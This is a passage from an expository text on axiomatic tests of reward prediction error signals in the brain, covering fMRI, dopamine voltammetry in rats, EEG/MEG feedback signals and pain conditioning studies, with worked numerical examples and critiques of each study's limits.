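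In the procedure Caplin describes, the researchers averaged the signal over all the voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain image) in the nucleus accumbens and converted it to a percentage change from the session's baseline. They then ran a regression with a separate indicator variable for each combination of prize and lottery. For example, the indicator for "won $5 from the lottery with a 0.25 chance of winning" equals 1 when the subject learns of that outcome and 0 at other times. Its coefficient is the estimate of δ for that prize and lottery. The eight possible combinations give eight estimates, which are all that is needed to test the axioms. The calculation uses no reward values or learning rate, whereas most researchers would compute an RPE for each trial and look for brain activity that follows it.

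The researchers also had to decide which voxels belong to the nucleus accumbens. They relied mainly on anatomical location and checked the results with regions chosen by their response to a particular stimulus. Anatomy is a safer basis for this test than correlation with a computed RPE, because picking the voxels that correlate best would select for the pattern being tested, using an assumed formula.

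The researchers got the eight estimates by treating all the data as if they came from a single subject. This reduces noise but can hide differences between people. Suppose eight of the 12 subjects had the RPE signal from the worked example with these prizes, and the other four had the salience signal. At win probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the average response to a win would be 7.5, 5 and 2.5, and the average response to a loss would be about −0.8, −1.7 and −2.5. The average response to both certain outcomes would be 0. These averages satisfy all three axioms, even though a third of the subjects violate two of them. Averaging can also hide differences within one person's brain, because each voxel contains many cells. A pass is therefore evidence about a region's combined activity, and some of the people or cells contributing to it may behave differently.

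The estimated responses satisfied the axioms. Caplin adds that the inferred rewards and expectations were "sensible". The axioms alone do not guarantee this, because a signal that ranked losing $5 above winning $5 could also satisfy them.

When the researchers looked at how the response developed over time, however, they found signs of two signals that differed in timing and size. Caplin and colleagues interpret the evidence as separate signals for positive and negative prediction errors. Two signals can satisfy the axioms together even if neither does alone. For example, one signal could equal the RPE when the RPE is positive and 0 otherwise. In the $5 experiment, its response to a win falls from 7.5 to 2.5 as winning becomes more likely, while its response to a loss is always 0. This violates A2, which requires the response to a loss to fall as well. A signal that carries only the negative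 errors violates A2 for the same reason. Their sum is the full RPE, which satisfies every axiom. If the nucleus accumbens works like this, its total activity encodes an RPE, but neither signal does so alone.

Caplin also asks whether the numbers the test yields are "beliefs" and "rewards" in the ordinary sense. The theorem guarantees only that some assignment of numbers fits the signal. To justify those names, researchers would have to connect the numbers to something else they can observe, such as the subjects' choices or their responses to obviously rewarding events.

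### The region that failed

In *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) extended the test to other parts of the brain. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex passed. Signals that fit an RPE model are therefore common in the human brain, but the test cannot show which region computes the error, which ones only receive it, or whether dopamine is responsible for each signal.

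Activity in the anterior insula, the front part of a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, did not meet the conditions. Rutledge and colleagues conclude that no RPE model can account for the measured activity, and suggest that the region may instead encode something related to salience.

Breaking any one axiom rules out every RPE model. If a signal violates A1, as salience does, winning would have to be more rewarding than losing to explain the responses at one chance of winning, and less rewarding to explain those at another. We cannot fix this by changing the model's assumptions about how bad it is to lose $5, how people form expectations from the odds, or how strongly the signal reacts to bad news. A violation of A2 creates the same kind of contradiction about which lottery has the higher expected reward.

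When Li and colleagues first failed to find a prediction error in the striatum, they could attribute the failure to their formula. Anyone who still holds that the insula encodes a prediction error would have to argue that the measured differences were noise, or that the subjects' beliefs or valuations changed during the experiment.

Still, the failure concerns the region's overall activity. If a minority of cells encoded an RPE while the rest responded to salience, the combined signal would fail. There is some evidence for such a mixture. In *Asymmetric coding of reward prediction errors in human insula and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex*, Hoy, Quiroga-Martinez and colleagues (2025) start from conflicting reports of signed errors, which distinguish good surprises from bad ones, and unsigned errors, which do not. They propose that the insula responds to both good and bad surprises, but unequally.

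### Salience or risk?

Research on the insula offers a more exact candidate than salience, which is a loose term. Preuschoff, Quartz and Bossaerts (2008), in *Human Insula Activation Reflects Risk Prediction Errors As Well As Risk*, start from the idea that a learner has to predict how far off its reward predictions are likely to be, as well as the rewards themselves. They measure risk as the variance of the reward, which is the expected size of the squared RPE. The error in this prediction is

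risk prediction error = (RPE)² − expected (RPE)²

It is positive when the reward turns out to be further from its expected value than the person had predicted, in either direction.

Preuschoff and colleagues scanned 19 people as they played 90 rounds of a card game with ten cards, numbered 1 to 10. The player first guessed whether the second card would be higher or lower than the first. The player then saw the first card and, about seven seconds later, the second. A correct guess won $1 and a wrong one lost $1.

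Suppose the player guesses "lower" and the first card is a 3. Two of the nine remaining cards would win, so the expected reward is about −$0.56 and the expected squared error is 0.69. If the second card is a 2, the player wins $1. The RPE is 1.56 and its square is 2.42, so the risk prediction error is 2.42 − 0.69 = 1.73. Suppose instead that the first card is an 8. Seven of the nine remaining cards would win, so the expected reward is $0.56, and the expected squared error is again 0.69. If the player wins, the RPE is 0.44 and its square is 0.20, so the risk prediction error is 0.20 − 0.69 = −0.49. Both rounds end with a $1 win and a positive RPE, but their risk prediction errors have opposite signs.

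Activity in the anterior insula rose with the risk prediction error, which accounted for 65% of the variation in average activation on the right side. Preuschoff and colleagues located the region using only responses to the first card, so responses to the second card were a good independent test. The pattern and size of the activation matched there too. A slightly different part of the insula tracked the predicted risk itself, with a delay of about five seconds.

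Activation did not fit the pattern of the other trials when the first card was a 1 or a 10. In these cases the player already knows the outcome, so the second card brings no risk prediction error. Preuschoff and colleagues argue that these trials are a special case because they involve no risk. That may be right, but the formula alone can't explain the difference, because it gives these trials an error of 0, the same as any other outcome that was exactly as surprising as predicted.

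A risk prediction error would fail the axioms as simple salience does. In the $5 experiment, when the chance of winning is 0.25 or 0.75, it is 37.5 for the less likely outcome and −12.5 for the more likely one. It is 0 for both outcomes at even odds and for both certain outcomes. The win and loss lines cross, which violates A1, and slope in opposite directions, which violates A2, but the signal satisfies A3. The insula's failure to satisfy the axioms therefore does not show whether it encodes simple salience or a risk prediction error.

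The order of the eight responses could, however, distinguish salience from a risk prediction error. If salience is the absolute value of the RPE, a win with a probability of 0.75 evokes a larger response than a certain win, because it is slightly surprising. If the signal is a risk prediction error, the same win evokes a smaller response than a certain win, because the person expected more of a surprise than they got. At even odds, the response should be larger than the response to a certain outcome if the signal is salience, and equal to it if the signal is a risk prediction error. Neither comparison requires an assumption about how rewarding $5 is, as long as a win and a loss are about equally far from the expectation at even odds.

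People may also judge risk differently. *Risk and risk prediction error signals in anterior insula*, a review, points out that earlier work had correlated insula activity only with objective measures of risk and risk prediction error, although a person's optimism or tolerance for risk could produce subjective versions of both. In nearby regions, activity had been found to reflect objective risk in the anterior cingulate cortex and subjective risk in the inferior frontal gyrus.

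*The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* (Kim, Hellrung and colleagues, 2025) compared the subjective and objective versions of the error in 41 people. Visual cues predicted drops of pleasant, unpleasant or neutral liquid with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1. To match the pleasant and unpleasant liquids, the researchers had each person bid how hard they would squeeze a handgrip to receive or avoid another drop. During the task, subjects rated outcomes and many of the cues. The subjective error was the absolute difference between the ratings of the outcome and the cue. The objective error used fixed values of +1 for a pleasant liquid, −1 for an unpleasant one and 0 for a neutral one or none.

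The anterior insula mainly tracked the subjective errors, while the middle of the insula mainly tracked the objective ones. This supports the idea that the area that failed the axiomatic test carries an unsigned signal, and it extends the finding from money to taste. But the signal did depend partly on whether the liquid was pleasant, because it appeared for both pleasant and unpleasant liquids when the outcome arrived but mostly for unpleasant ones at the cue.

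Kim and colleagues use the term "risk prediction error" for the absolute difference between an outcome and its expected value, without subtracting the expected squared error as Preuschoff and colleagues do. In their design, when a pleasant liquid worth 1 arrives half the time, the expected value is 0.5 and the error is 0.5 in size whether or not the liquid comes. Its square is 0.25, which equals the variance that a well-informed person would have predicted. By the formula from the card game, the objective risk prediction error is therefore 0 at every outcome in the experiment. The signal that the study found in the middle of the insula when outcomes arrived must be something simpler, such as a larger response to outcomes that were uncertain beforehand.

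These studies strengthen the case that the anterior insula responds to surprises in both directions, but they have not settled which formula describes the response. The joint-test objection applies to them because they rely on assigned values or ratings.

### From blood oxygen to dopamine

None of the imaging studies measured dopamine. They measured blood oxygen, which changes over several seconds when cells in a region become more or less active, whichever chemical drives them. Other measurements from the same region can also give different results. In *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials from the human nucleus accumbens*, Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015) recorded electrical activity from epilepsy patients and did not find a unified RPE.

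The monkey recordings came closer to measuring dopamine, because they showed when individual dopamine neurons fired. But how much dopamine reaches other cells also depends on how much each burst of firing releases, how far the dopamine spreads and how quickly cells take it back up.

Hart (2012), in *Neural Representation of Economic Parameters by Dopamine Release*, measured dopamine itself in the nucleus accumbens of rats, and published the experiment with Rutledge, Glimcher and Paul Phillips in 2014. Hart used fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, taking ten readings a second. This method rapidly varies the voltage on a thin carbon fibre in the brain and measures the current that flows when dopamine molecules lose electrons at the fibre's surface. The current is proportional to the dopamine concentration, but changes in acidity also affect the current. Hart separated the two effects statistically,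 using recordings in which electrical stimulation had triggered dopamine release. The analysis subtracts the signal recorded just before the reward, so it shows changes in dopamine, not the absolute level.

Hart implanted electrodes in eight rats. Four completed the experiment, with six usable electrodes between them. The rats pressed one of two levers and received food pellets five seconds later. The "rich" lever gave four pellets with probability 0.75 and one pellet with probability 0.25, and the "poor" lever reversed these odds. In the theory's terms, the prizes are four pellets and one pellet, and the levers are uncertain lotteries. To test A3, Hart then retrained the rats with the rich lever always giving four pellets and the poor lever always giving one.

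Because rats can't be told the odds, Hart used their choices to check that they had learned them. Hart included a recording session with uncertain prizes only if the rat chose the rich lever in at least 49 of its 80 free choices. On average, the rats chose it 72% of the time when the prizes were uncertain and 85% when they were certain. In half of each session's trials, only one lever was available, which ensured that the rats also sampled the poor lever.

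The average prize is 3.25 pellets from the rich lever and 1.75 from the poor one. If reward is measured in pellets, four pellets give an RPE of 2.25 from the poor lever and 0.75 from the rich one. One pellet gives −0.75 from the poor lever and −2.25 from the rich one. A salience signal would be larger for four pellets than for one on the poor lever but smaller on the rich lever, so it would violate A1. The design also avoids trials with no food, which might attract attention for other reasons.

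Hart chose when to measure the response from separate data. Before each session the rat received a pellet without warning, and dopamine most often peaked two seconds later, so the main analysis averaged the signal over about one second centred on that moment. Each electrode gave two comparisons for A1, two for A2 and one for A3.

| Axiom | Comparison | Result | Probability of a count at least this high by chance |
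|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Four pellets against one, from the same lever | Larger for four in 12 of 12 | Less than 0.001 |
| A2 | Poor lever against rich, for the same prize | Larger for the poor lever in 10 of 12 | 0.019 |
| A3 | Four certain pellets against one certain pellet | Larger for four in 4 of 6 | 0.34 |

Tests on the average responses gave the same result. On each lever, four pellets evoked significantly more dopamine than one, and each prize evoked significantly more when it came from the poor lever. Responses to prizes that were certain did not differ significantly.

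The evidence is strongest for A1 and reasonable for A2, although the 12 comparisons are not fully independent because they come from six electrodes in four animals. It is weaker for A3, which requires two responses to be equal, because a small sample can easily fail to reveal a real difference. With only six electrodes, even a five-to-one split would have had an 11% probability by chance, so the count could have revealed a violation only if all six had agreed.

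The result also depends heavily on timing, since only one brief part of the dopamine response passed. Hart later repeated the analysis for 118 windows of different lengths and positions in the five seconds after the reward. Four pellets reliably evoked more dopamine than one in windows centred between 1.4 and 2.8 seconds. But the difference between levers was consistent enough only in windows centred at 2.0 or 2.1 seconds, and some windows earlier than 1 second or later than 2.5 seconds violated A3. Hart had chosen the original window using the unexpected pellets, so the result is much less likely to be luck than if it were the best of all 118.

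Hart accepts that dopamine may also carry other signals. In a different task, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*).

### What "symmetric" means

The published title of the rat paper states that dopamine release "symmetrically encodes" the RPE, meaning that one pellet fewer than expected lowers dopamine by as much as one pellet more than expected raises it. The rats always received some food, so gains and losses here are relative to what they expected.

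The axioms do not require dopamine to respond symmetrically to positive and negative errors, so Hart had to use a specific formula to test for symmetry, with the number of pellets as the reward and the lottery's average as the expectation. A straight line fitted to the 36 responses rose by 0.038 nanoamperes, or roughly 1 nanomolar of dopamine, per pellet of prediction error. Separate lines for positive and negative errors had nearly the same slope, 0.037 and 0.040 respectively, and did not fit the data significantly better than the single line.

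The question matters because Hannah Bayer and Glimcher reported in 2005 that the firing rates of dopamine neurons in monkeys followed positive errors but not negative ones. They proposed that a second system might handle the negative ones. They and their colleagues later found that the length of the pauses in firing did encode negative errors. Dopamine lingers outside cells, so its concentration could reflect both the bursts and the pauses. Hart concludes that, for errors of the size in this task, the rat brain would not need a second system to signal negative errors to the nucleus accumbens.

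However, the data do not establish the symmetry very firmly. Each slope has a standard error of 0.025, so neither is clearly different from zero by itself, and one could be considerably steeper than the other without the test detecting it. The straight line also accounts for only 19% of the variation between responses.

Hart's other main experiment, in which a cue signalled that food might come and the rats did not have to press a lever to get it, had a different result. Dopamine rose about five times as steeply with positive errors as it fell with negative ones, and the slope for negative errors was not significantly different from zero. Hart analysed these data by regression, but they are also relevant to the axioms. If the response to getting no food really was the same whatever the probability of food, while the response to food varied with that probability, the signal would violate A2.

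Hart offers two explanations. The errors may have been larger in the cue task, since dopamine varied over a much wider range there, and a concentration that is already low cannot fall much further. Or the type of bad outcome may matter, which was a smaller meal in the lever task but no meal in the cue task. Omitting the meal may draw the animal's attention in a way that offsets the fall in dopamine.

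## Which signals have failed the test?

Several signals besides the anterior insula's have failed the test, including one that psychologists have long used as a marker of the RPE. Some of these signals contradict the axioms, while others show no sign of varying with expectation, which is weaker evidence that they don't encode the RPE.

### The feedback-related negativity

About a quarter of a second after people learn the result of a gamble, electrodes over the front and middle of the scalp record a more negative voltage for a loss than for a win. Psychologists call this difference the feedback-related negativity (FRN). In 2002 Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed that it arises when dopamine carries an RPE to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Much evidence fits their theory. For example, the FRN is often larger for unexpected outcomes and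 nearly vanishes when people know the outcome in advance.

Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012), in *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, tested this evidence more strictly. They gave 17 people £40 each and had them play gambles that won or lost £1, with the same five probabilities as in Caplin and Dean's experiment. Each person saw each of the eight possible types of outcome about 45 times. The researchers simultaneously recorded voltages on the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG) and the brain's weak magnetic fields with magnetoencephalography (MEG). Both methods can track changes that happen over milliseconds.

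As in earlier studies, the difference in the FRN between losses and wins shrank as the outcome became more likely. But the separate responses to wins and losses did not fit an RPE. For both, the voltage was more negative when the outcome was unlikely. So as the chance of winning rises, the response to a win rises and the response to a loss falls, which violates A2 because no single ranking of the lotteries could explain both.

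The subtraction that produces the FRN hides this contradiction. The table again uses prizes of plus and minus $5 and compares a pure RPE with a mixed signal equal to the RPE minus 1.5 times its absolute value. The columns give the probability of the outcome that occurred, so a loss in the 0.25 column comes from a lottery with a 0.75 chance of winning.

| Signal | Response | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
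|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPE | Win | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| RPE | Loss | −7.5 | −5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| RPE | Loss minus win | −15 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Mixed | Win | −3.75 | −2.5 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Mixed | Loss | −18.75 | −12.5 | −6.25 | 0 |
| Mixed | Loss minus win | −15 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The mixed signal violates A2 in the same way as the recorded voltages, but the difference between its responses to losses and wins is the same as the RPE's. This is because subtracting one response from the other removes anything that equally surprising wins and losses have in common.

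The same arithmetic can be used to defend the theory. Sambrook and Goslin (2015) warn that analysing wins and losses separately can mislead, because brain responses to the size of a surprise may overlap with an RPE signal at the same electrodes. Talmi and colleagues also raise this possibility. The total voltage would then fail the test even though one of its components was a true RPE. But when Sambrook and Goslin separated the overlapping components statistically, they found one that grew with the size of positive errors and none that tracked the size of negative errors. The component they found fails A2 even on its own, because it responds only to positive errors.

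The magnetic recordings gave a more favourable result. Nobody knew what an RPE would look like in MEG, so Talmi and colleagues searched all the sensors from 100 to 600 milliseconds after the outcome. They looked for a signal whose responses to wins and losses changed in opposite directions as the outcome became more likely, and excluded any signal that differed between certain wins and certain losses. One signal near the midline, about 320 milliseconds after the outcome, met both criteria.

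They describe this signal as only "weakly satisfying" the criteria. Neighbouring probabilities, such as 0.25 and 0.5, did not produce significantly different responses. A1 requires comparing a win and a loss from the same uncertain lottery. They made only one such comparison, at even odds, and the responses did differ significantly. They also did not correct for the number of places and moments they searched. Because they selected the signal for its pattern, finding the same pattern in follow-up tests on the same data adds little evidence.

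Another magnetic signal, about 200 milliseconds after the outcome, had a waveform similar to the FRN's and distinguished wins from losses, but it did not vary with their probability. A researcher judging by its shape alone could easily have mistaken it for a prediction error.

### Money and shocks

If the FRN reflects an RPE, being spared an expected shock should affect it in the same way as winning money. Talmi, Atkinson and El Deredy tested this in 2013 with money in one session and painful shocks in another (*The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*). As usual, the voltage was more negative when people missed an expected reward than when they received an unexpected one. But it was also more negative when they were unexpectedly spared pain than when they unexpectedly received it. They concluded that the FRN reflects whether an outcome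 is more or less salient than expected, not whether it is better or worse.

This result does not violate any of the axioms. An RPE model could fit the responses to pain by ranking a shock as more rewarding than no shock. We reject that model because we already know that people dislike shocks. Salience also means something different here than in the $5 example, where it depended on how surprising an outcome was. A shock is more salient than no shock however likely the shock is. The difference between actual and expected salience therefore has the same form as an RPE model, with salience in place of reward, and can satisfy A1, A2 and A3.

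Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, found the same pattern without using pain. The voltage was more negative when people missed a gain than when they received one, and more negative when they avoided a loss than when they suffered one. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, also interpreted responses to money and shocks in terms of salience.

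Holroyd disagreed with the 2013 study. In *Reward positivity*, named after a newer term for the FRN when measured as wins minus losses, Heydari and Holroyd (2016) had people explore a virtual maze. Feedback announced money or no money in one condition and a shock or no shock in the other. The voltage was more positive when the feedback announced no shock than when it announced a shock, which is the order an RPE requires and the opposite of what the 2013 study had found. However, the response came later in the shock condition than in the money condition, so the two may not be the same signal.

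*Temporal dissociation of salience and prediction error responses* used a pleasant and an unpleasant taste, matched so that one was about as pleasant as the other was unpleasant. In an axiomatic analysis, the researchers found a response to salience and, at 285 milliseconds, a prediction error for the unpleasant taste. They did not find the signal that the theory of the feedback-related negativity (FRN) requires, which would place both tastes on a single scale from bad to good.

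The theory still has support. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) reports that as people learn, the signal follows positive errors back to earlier cues, which temporal-difference learning predicts. But evidence about positive errors cannot resolve the problem with A2, which depends on how the responses to good and bad outcomes relate to each other.

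### Inside the nucleus accumbens

The nucleus accumbens passed the test in the scanner, but recordings from electrodes inside it gave a different result. Stenner and colleagues studied six epilepsy patients who had electrodes there as part of their treatment, and got usable recordings from five. The electrodes measured local field potentials, which mainly reflect the input that nearby cells receive. The patients made 200 choices between nothing and a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing. Possible wins ranged from 25 cents to €1, and losses from 5 cents to €2.

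In all five patients, the voltage after the outcome correlated with the RPE, calculated as the amount won or lost minus the gamble's average value. When the researchers entered the RPE's components as three separate variables, the voltage depended on whether the patient had won or lost, but neither the size of the win or loss nor the gamble's average value had a significant effect.

In this design, a signal that only separates wins from losses is easy to mistake for an RPE. If a gamble has an even chance of winning x or losing y, the RPE is (x + y)/2 after a win and −(x + y)/2 after a loss. It is always positive after a win and negative after a loss, and only its size varies between gambles. Suppose one gamble offers a gain of €1 or a loss of 50 cents, and another offers a gain of 40 cents or a loss of 10 cents. The RPEs are ±75 cents for the first and ±25 cents for the second. A signal of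 +1 for any win and −1 for any loss has a correlation of 0.89 with these RPEs.

The original axioms could not have ruled out this signal, because two different gambles with even odds never yield the same two prizes. Stenner and colleagues had to assume that reward was proportional to money. The patients' choices give that assumption some support. Four of the six patients accepted gambles with a positive average much more often than gambles with a negative one, and one of these four accepted 59% of the first kind and 8% of the second. These patients clearly cared about the amounts, even though the voltage did not reflect them.

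The one exception was a patient whose fast electrical activity after the outcome rose with the amount received and fell with the gamble's average value, as an RPE should. But this patient accepted good and bad gambles almost equally often, 77% and 75% of the time, so it is unclear what expectation the activity could reflect.

In three other patients, activity before the outcome was related to the gamble's average value, but its timing and frequency varied between patients. Stenner and colleagues suggest that fMRI may be too slow to separate this activity from the later response to the outcome. A scan might then show a single RPE where the electrodes show two signals, one for the expectation and a later one for the win or loss.

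The evidence comes from only five people, who were taking various epilepsy drugs. Because the odds never changed, the experiment could not detect a signal that depends on the probability of winning but not on the amount.

### Pain and the threat of shock

An aversive prediction error is the punishment received minus the punishment expected, so it is positive when an outcome is worse than expected. The axioms apply to it unchanged, with "shock" and "no shock" as the prizes. But a region that never responds to anything would also satisfy them, because an RPE model can treat all outcomes as equally rewarding. Researchers who study pain therefore usually also require that a shock evoke a different response from no shock, and that expectation affect the responses to both. When they report that a region failed A2, they may mean only that they found no effect of expectation.

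Ojala, Tzovara and colleagues (2022), in *Asymmetric representation of aversive prediction errors in Pavlovian threat conditioning*, compare their results with an earlier experiment that had found an aversive prediction error. In that experiment, people chose between two options, each with a changing chance of painful heat on the forearm. A computed error correlated with activity in many regions, including the anterior insula, but largely the same regions responded to the heat itself. Only the periaqueductal gray, a small area in the midbrain, met all three conditions. The ventral striatum failed the stricter versions of A1 and A2 because neither pain nor the expectation of pain detectably changed its activity. This region includes the nucleus accumbens, which had passed the test when the outcomes were money, so a result for one kind of outcome may not hold for another, even in the same region.

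Ojala and colleagues point out that the expectations in the heat experiment came from a learning model fitted to people's choices. This brings back part of the joint-test problem, because a poor model would misplace trials on the scale from low to high expectation. They avoided the problem by using fixed odds, showing 21 people triangles in four colours that were followed by a shock 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the time, depending on the colour.

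In an initial regression that included both the outcome and the signed prediction error, activity in two areas correlated with the error. One was in the upper middle part of the frontal lobes. But a separate analysis of each condition showed that the frontal correlation came almost entirely from trials without a shock. Activity was lower when the absence of a shock was more surprising, but responses to the shock itself showed no clear trend.

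The regression could not reveal this, because it combined the effect of expectation across both outcomes. Suppose a signal equals the prediction error when no shock comes and 0 when one does. With these four cues, it correlates at 0.80 with the full error, but it violates A2, as any one-sided signal does. Ojala and colleagues searched the whole brain and found no region that satisfied A2.

They suggest that the frontal activity may signal safety, or that the brain handles good and bad surprises in different places. Other pain experiments support the second idea. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* linked prediction errors about received pain mainly to the brainstem, the cerebellum and regions involved in emotion, and prediction errors about avoided pain to the frontal and parietal cortex. *Functional dissociation of stimulus intensity encoding and predictive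 coding of pain* found that the anterior insula responded differently to unexpected pain and unexpected relief. Willems and colleagues applied the axiomatic approach to omitted shocks and found that activity in the dopamine-producing midbrain was stronger when the shock had been more likely or more intense. Surprising omissions had the opposite effect in the frontal area that Ojala and colleagues identified.

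But their experiment is not strong evidence that aversive prediction errors are absent. Many of the comparisons within individual regions were inconclusive, including most of those for the periaqueductal gray. Ojala and colleagues estimate that a reliable test of expectation would need between 40 and several hundred people. Their subjects had also learned the odds imperfectly. Afterwards, they rated the chance of a shock at 15%, 44%, 55% and 79% on average; the true rates were 0%, 33%, 66% and 100%. If those ratings reflect what they expected during the scan, neither "certain" outcome was fully expected and expectations for the two middle cues differed by only 11 percentage points, which would have made even a true prediction error hard to detect.

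### Skin, pupils, heartbeat and breathing

A prediction error that showed up in the body would be much easier to measure than one in the brain. Therapists might use it to check whether a treatment session had surprised a patient enough to change a fearful memory. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* looked for such a signal in the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, and in pupil size, heartbeat and breathing. The researchers combined eight earlier experiments with 264 people, in which one cue led to a shock half the time and another never did. They also ran a new experiment with 29 people, in which three cues led to a shock 20%, 50% and 80% of the time.

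All four measures responded differently to a shock than to no shock after the same cue, as A1 requires. But skin conductance did not vary with expectation as a signed error should. In the combined data, a shock raised skin conductance, so worse outcomes produced larger responses. No shock after the 50% cue is better than expected, so it should have produced a smaller response than no shock after the safe cue, but it produced a larger one. Breathing showed the same conflict, and the pupil and heart responses did not fit a signed error either.

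The researchers count this as a failure of A2, but their version is stricter than Caplin and Dean's. The original version does not apply here because the safe cue never leads to a shock. The basic RPE model could fit these responses only if people expected something better than no shock from a cue that led to a shock half the time. That is impossible if the expectation must be a mean of the possible outcomes.

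In the new experiment, any of the three cues could lead to either outcome, so the original A2 does apply. The researchers made 24 comparisons between cues, six for each measure. The only significant difference was in the heart's response to a shock, between the 50% and 80% cues. The body's responses seemed to depend on whether a shock came, and little on how likely it had been.

A response to the shock alone would still correlate at 0.87 with the signed prediction error in this design, by the formula for known odds. Like the signal of reward alone in the $5 example, it would pass the original A1 and A2 and fail only A3. The researchers could not test A3 because none of the experiments had a cue that always led to a shock. Their case against a signed error in the new experiment therefore assumes that people expected different things from the three cues. The results were much the same when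 they analyzed only the second half of the trials, when people had had more time to learn the odds.

The responses did not fit an unsigned error either. At even odds, a shock and its absence are equally surprising, so they should evoke equal responses, but the response to the shock was larger. After the 80% cue, the absence of a shock is more surprising, yet the shock again evoked the larger response. The body might respond both to the shock and, less strongly, to surprise, which would explain why unexpected omissions had an effect in the combined data. To separate the two, the researchers suggest adding a cue that always leads to a shock, because a fully expected shock should cause almost no surprise.

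The study may also have missed an effect of expectation much smaller than the 20% difference in peak skin response that, according to its simulations, 29 people were enough to detect. The results still make these measures a poor way to monitor prediction errors in a single patient. The researchers draw no conclusion about the brain, which could compute a prediction error without affecting the skin or the heart.

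## Does passing prove that the signal is a reward prediction error?

A signal that passes the test fits at least one RPE model. This does not show that the brain contains the model's reward numbers, or that it uses the signal to learn.

It is plausible that dopamine responses that satisfy the axioms contribute to learning, but satisfying the axioms doesn't show that they do. The axioms concern only the size of the signal, so activity that had no effect on any other cell could satisfy all of them. Readers often infer a role in learning anyway. Wu and Glimcher (2018), in *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making*, write that activity in the ventral striatum met the axioms "in a way that could drive" the learning of reward values. *Neuroeconomics* (2014), a commentary on an axiomatic study of dopamine, has the subtitle "A Formal Test of Dopamine's Role in Reinforcement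 Learning". *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* argues that dopamine responses of this form are probably involved in learning because prediction errors are teaching signals.

### Three signals that pass

All three signals in this table satisfy A1, A2 and A3 in the experiment with prizes of plus and minus $5. The columns give the probability of winning.

| Signal | Outcome | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
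|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted RPE | Win | – | −7.5 | −5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Inverted RPE | Loss | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | – |
| RPE plus half its absolute value | Win | – | 11.25 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 0 |
| RPE plus half its absolute value | Loss | 0 | −1.25 | −2.5 | −3.75 | – |
| Confirmation signal | Win | – | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Confirmation signal | Loss | 0 | −7 | −5 | −2 | – |

The inverted RPE is the ordinary RPE multiplied by −1. An RPE model fits it by treating a loss as more rewarding than a win. A more natural reading is that the signal encodes punishment, with losing $5 as the punishment. Such signals may well exist. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia*, a review of how the brain controls pain, describes scanning studies in which the periaqueductal gray encoded aversive prediction errors. *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* reports that activity in the insula correlated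 with a computed error of this kind.

The second signal adds salience to the RPE. In general, RPE + k|RPE| multiplies positive errors by 1 + k and negative errors by 1 − k. If k is between −1 and 1, both multipliers are positive, so the responses have the same order as the RPEs and the signal passes. If k is 1 or more, the signal fails A2, because the response to a loss no longer falls as winning becomes more likely.

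This signal could come from two groups of cells, one encoding the RPE and the other salience, or from a single group that encodes the RPE but responds less strongly to negative errors. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, point out that dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing has much more room to rise than to fall. In Hart's cue task, dopamine rose about five times as steeply with positive errors as it fell with negative ones, which corresponds to a k of about 2/3. The two explanations predict the same eight responses, so repeating the experiment with more people could not separate them. Caplin and Dean accept this limit and argue that anyone who prefers one of two theories with the same axioms has to find a richer setting in which the theories' predictions differ.

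The asymmetry can also create what looks like a third kind of signal, one that encodes uncertainty. Averaged over wins and losses, the ordinary RPE is 0 for every lottery, but RPE + k|RPE| averages 20k·p(1 − p). For k = 0.5, that average is 1.875 when the win probability is 0.25 or 0.75, and 2.5 when it is 0.5. The average is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, although no cell needs to compute uncertainty.

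Niv and her co-authors use this asymmetry to explain why average activity ramps up before an uncertain reward, which the researchers who observed it had interpreted as a signal of uncertainty. When a reward is uncertain, prediction errors persist, and temporal-difference learning passes each one back towards the cue over later trials. Positive and negative errors would cancel in the average if they affected firing equally, but negative errors have less effect, so average activity rises before the reward by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

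The size of the confirmation signal, the strangest of the three, grows with the probability of the outcome that occurred, so an expected win evokes 7 and a surprising one only 2. We can fit an RPE model to it with the construction from the theorem's proof. The lotteries with win probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 get reward numbers of −2, −5 and −7. The certain win gets 0, and the certain loss can get −10. The axioms allow these numbers even though the implied expectation falls as winning becomes likelier and then jumps to its highest value when winning is certain, which is not how an expectation of reward should behave.

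### Requiring the expected direction

Experimenters can exclude the inverted RPE and the confirmation signal by also specifying the direction of each effect. A win must evoke a larger response than a loss, and either outcome must evoke a smaller response when winning was more likely. The inverted RPE fails the first requirement and the confirmation signal fails the second. Hart used this stricter test with the rats.

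In an early analysis of their scans, Caplin and Dean looked only at parts of the brain that responded positively to better prizes. This would have excluded any region with an inverted RPE before the test began.

*Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* uses a looser rule. The response may be higher or lower for a shock than for no shock, but it must change in the same direction when a shock was less likely. This rule excludes the confirmation signal but allows an error of either sign. That makes sense for a measure such as heart rate if a stronger reaction could be a rise or a fall.

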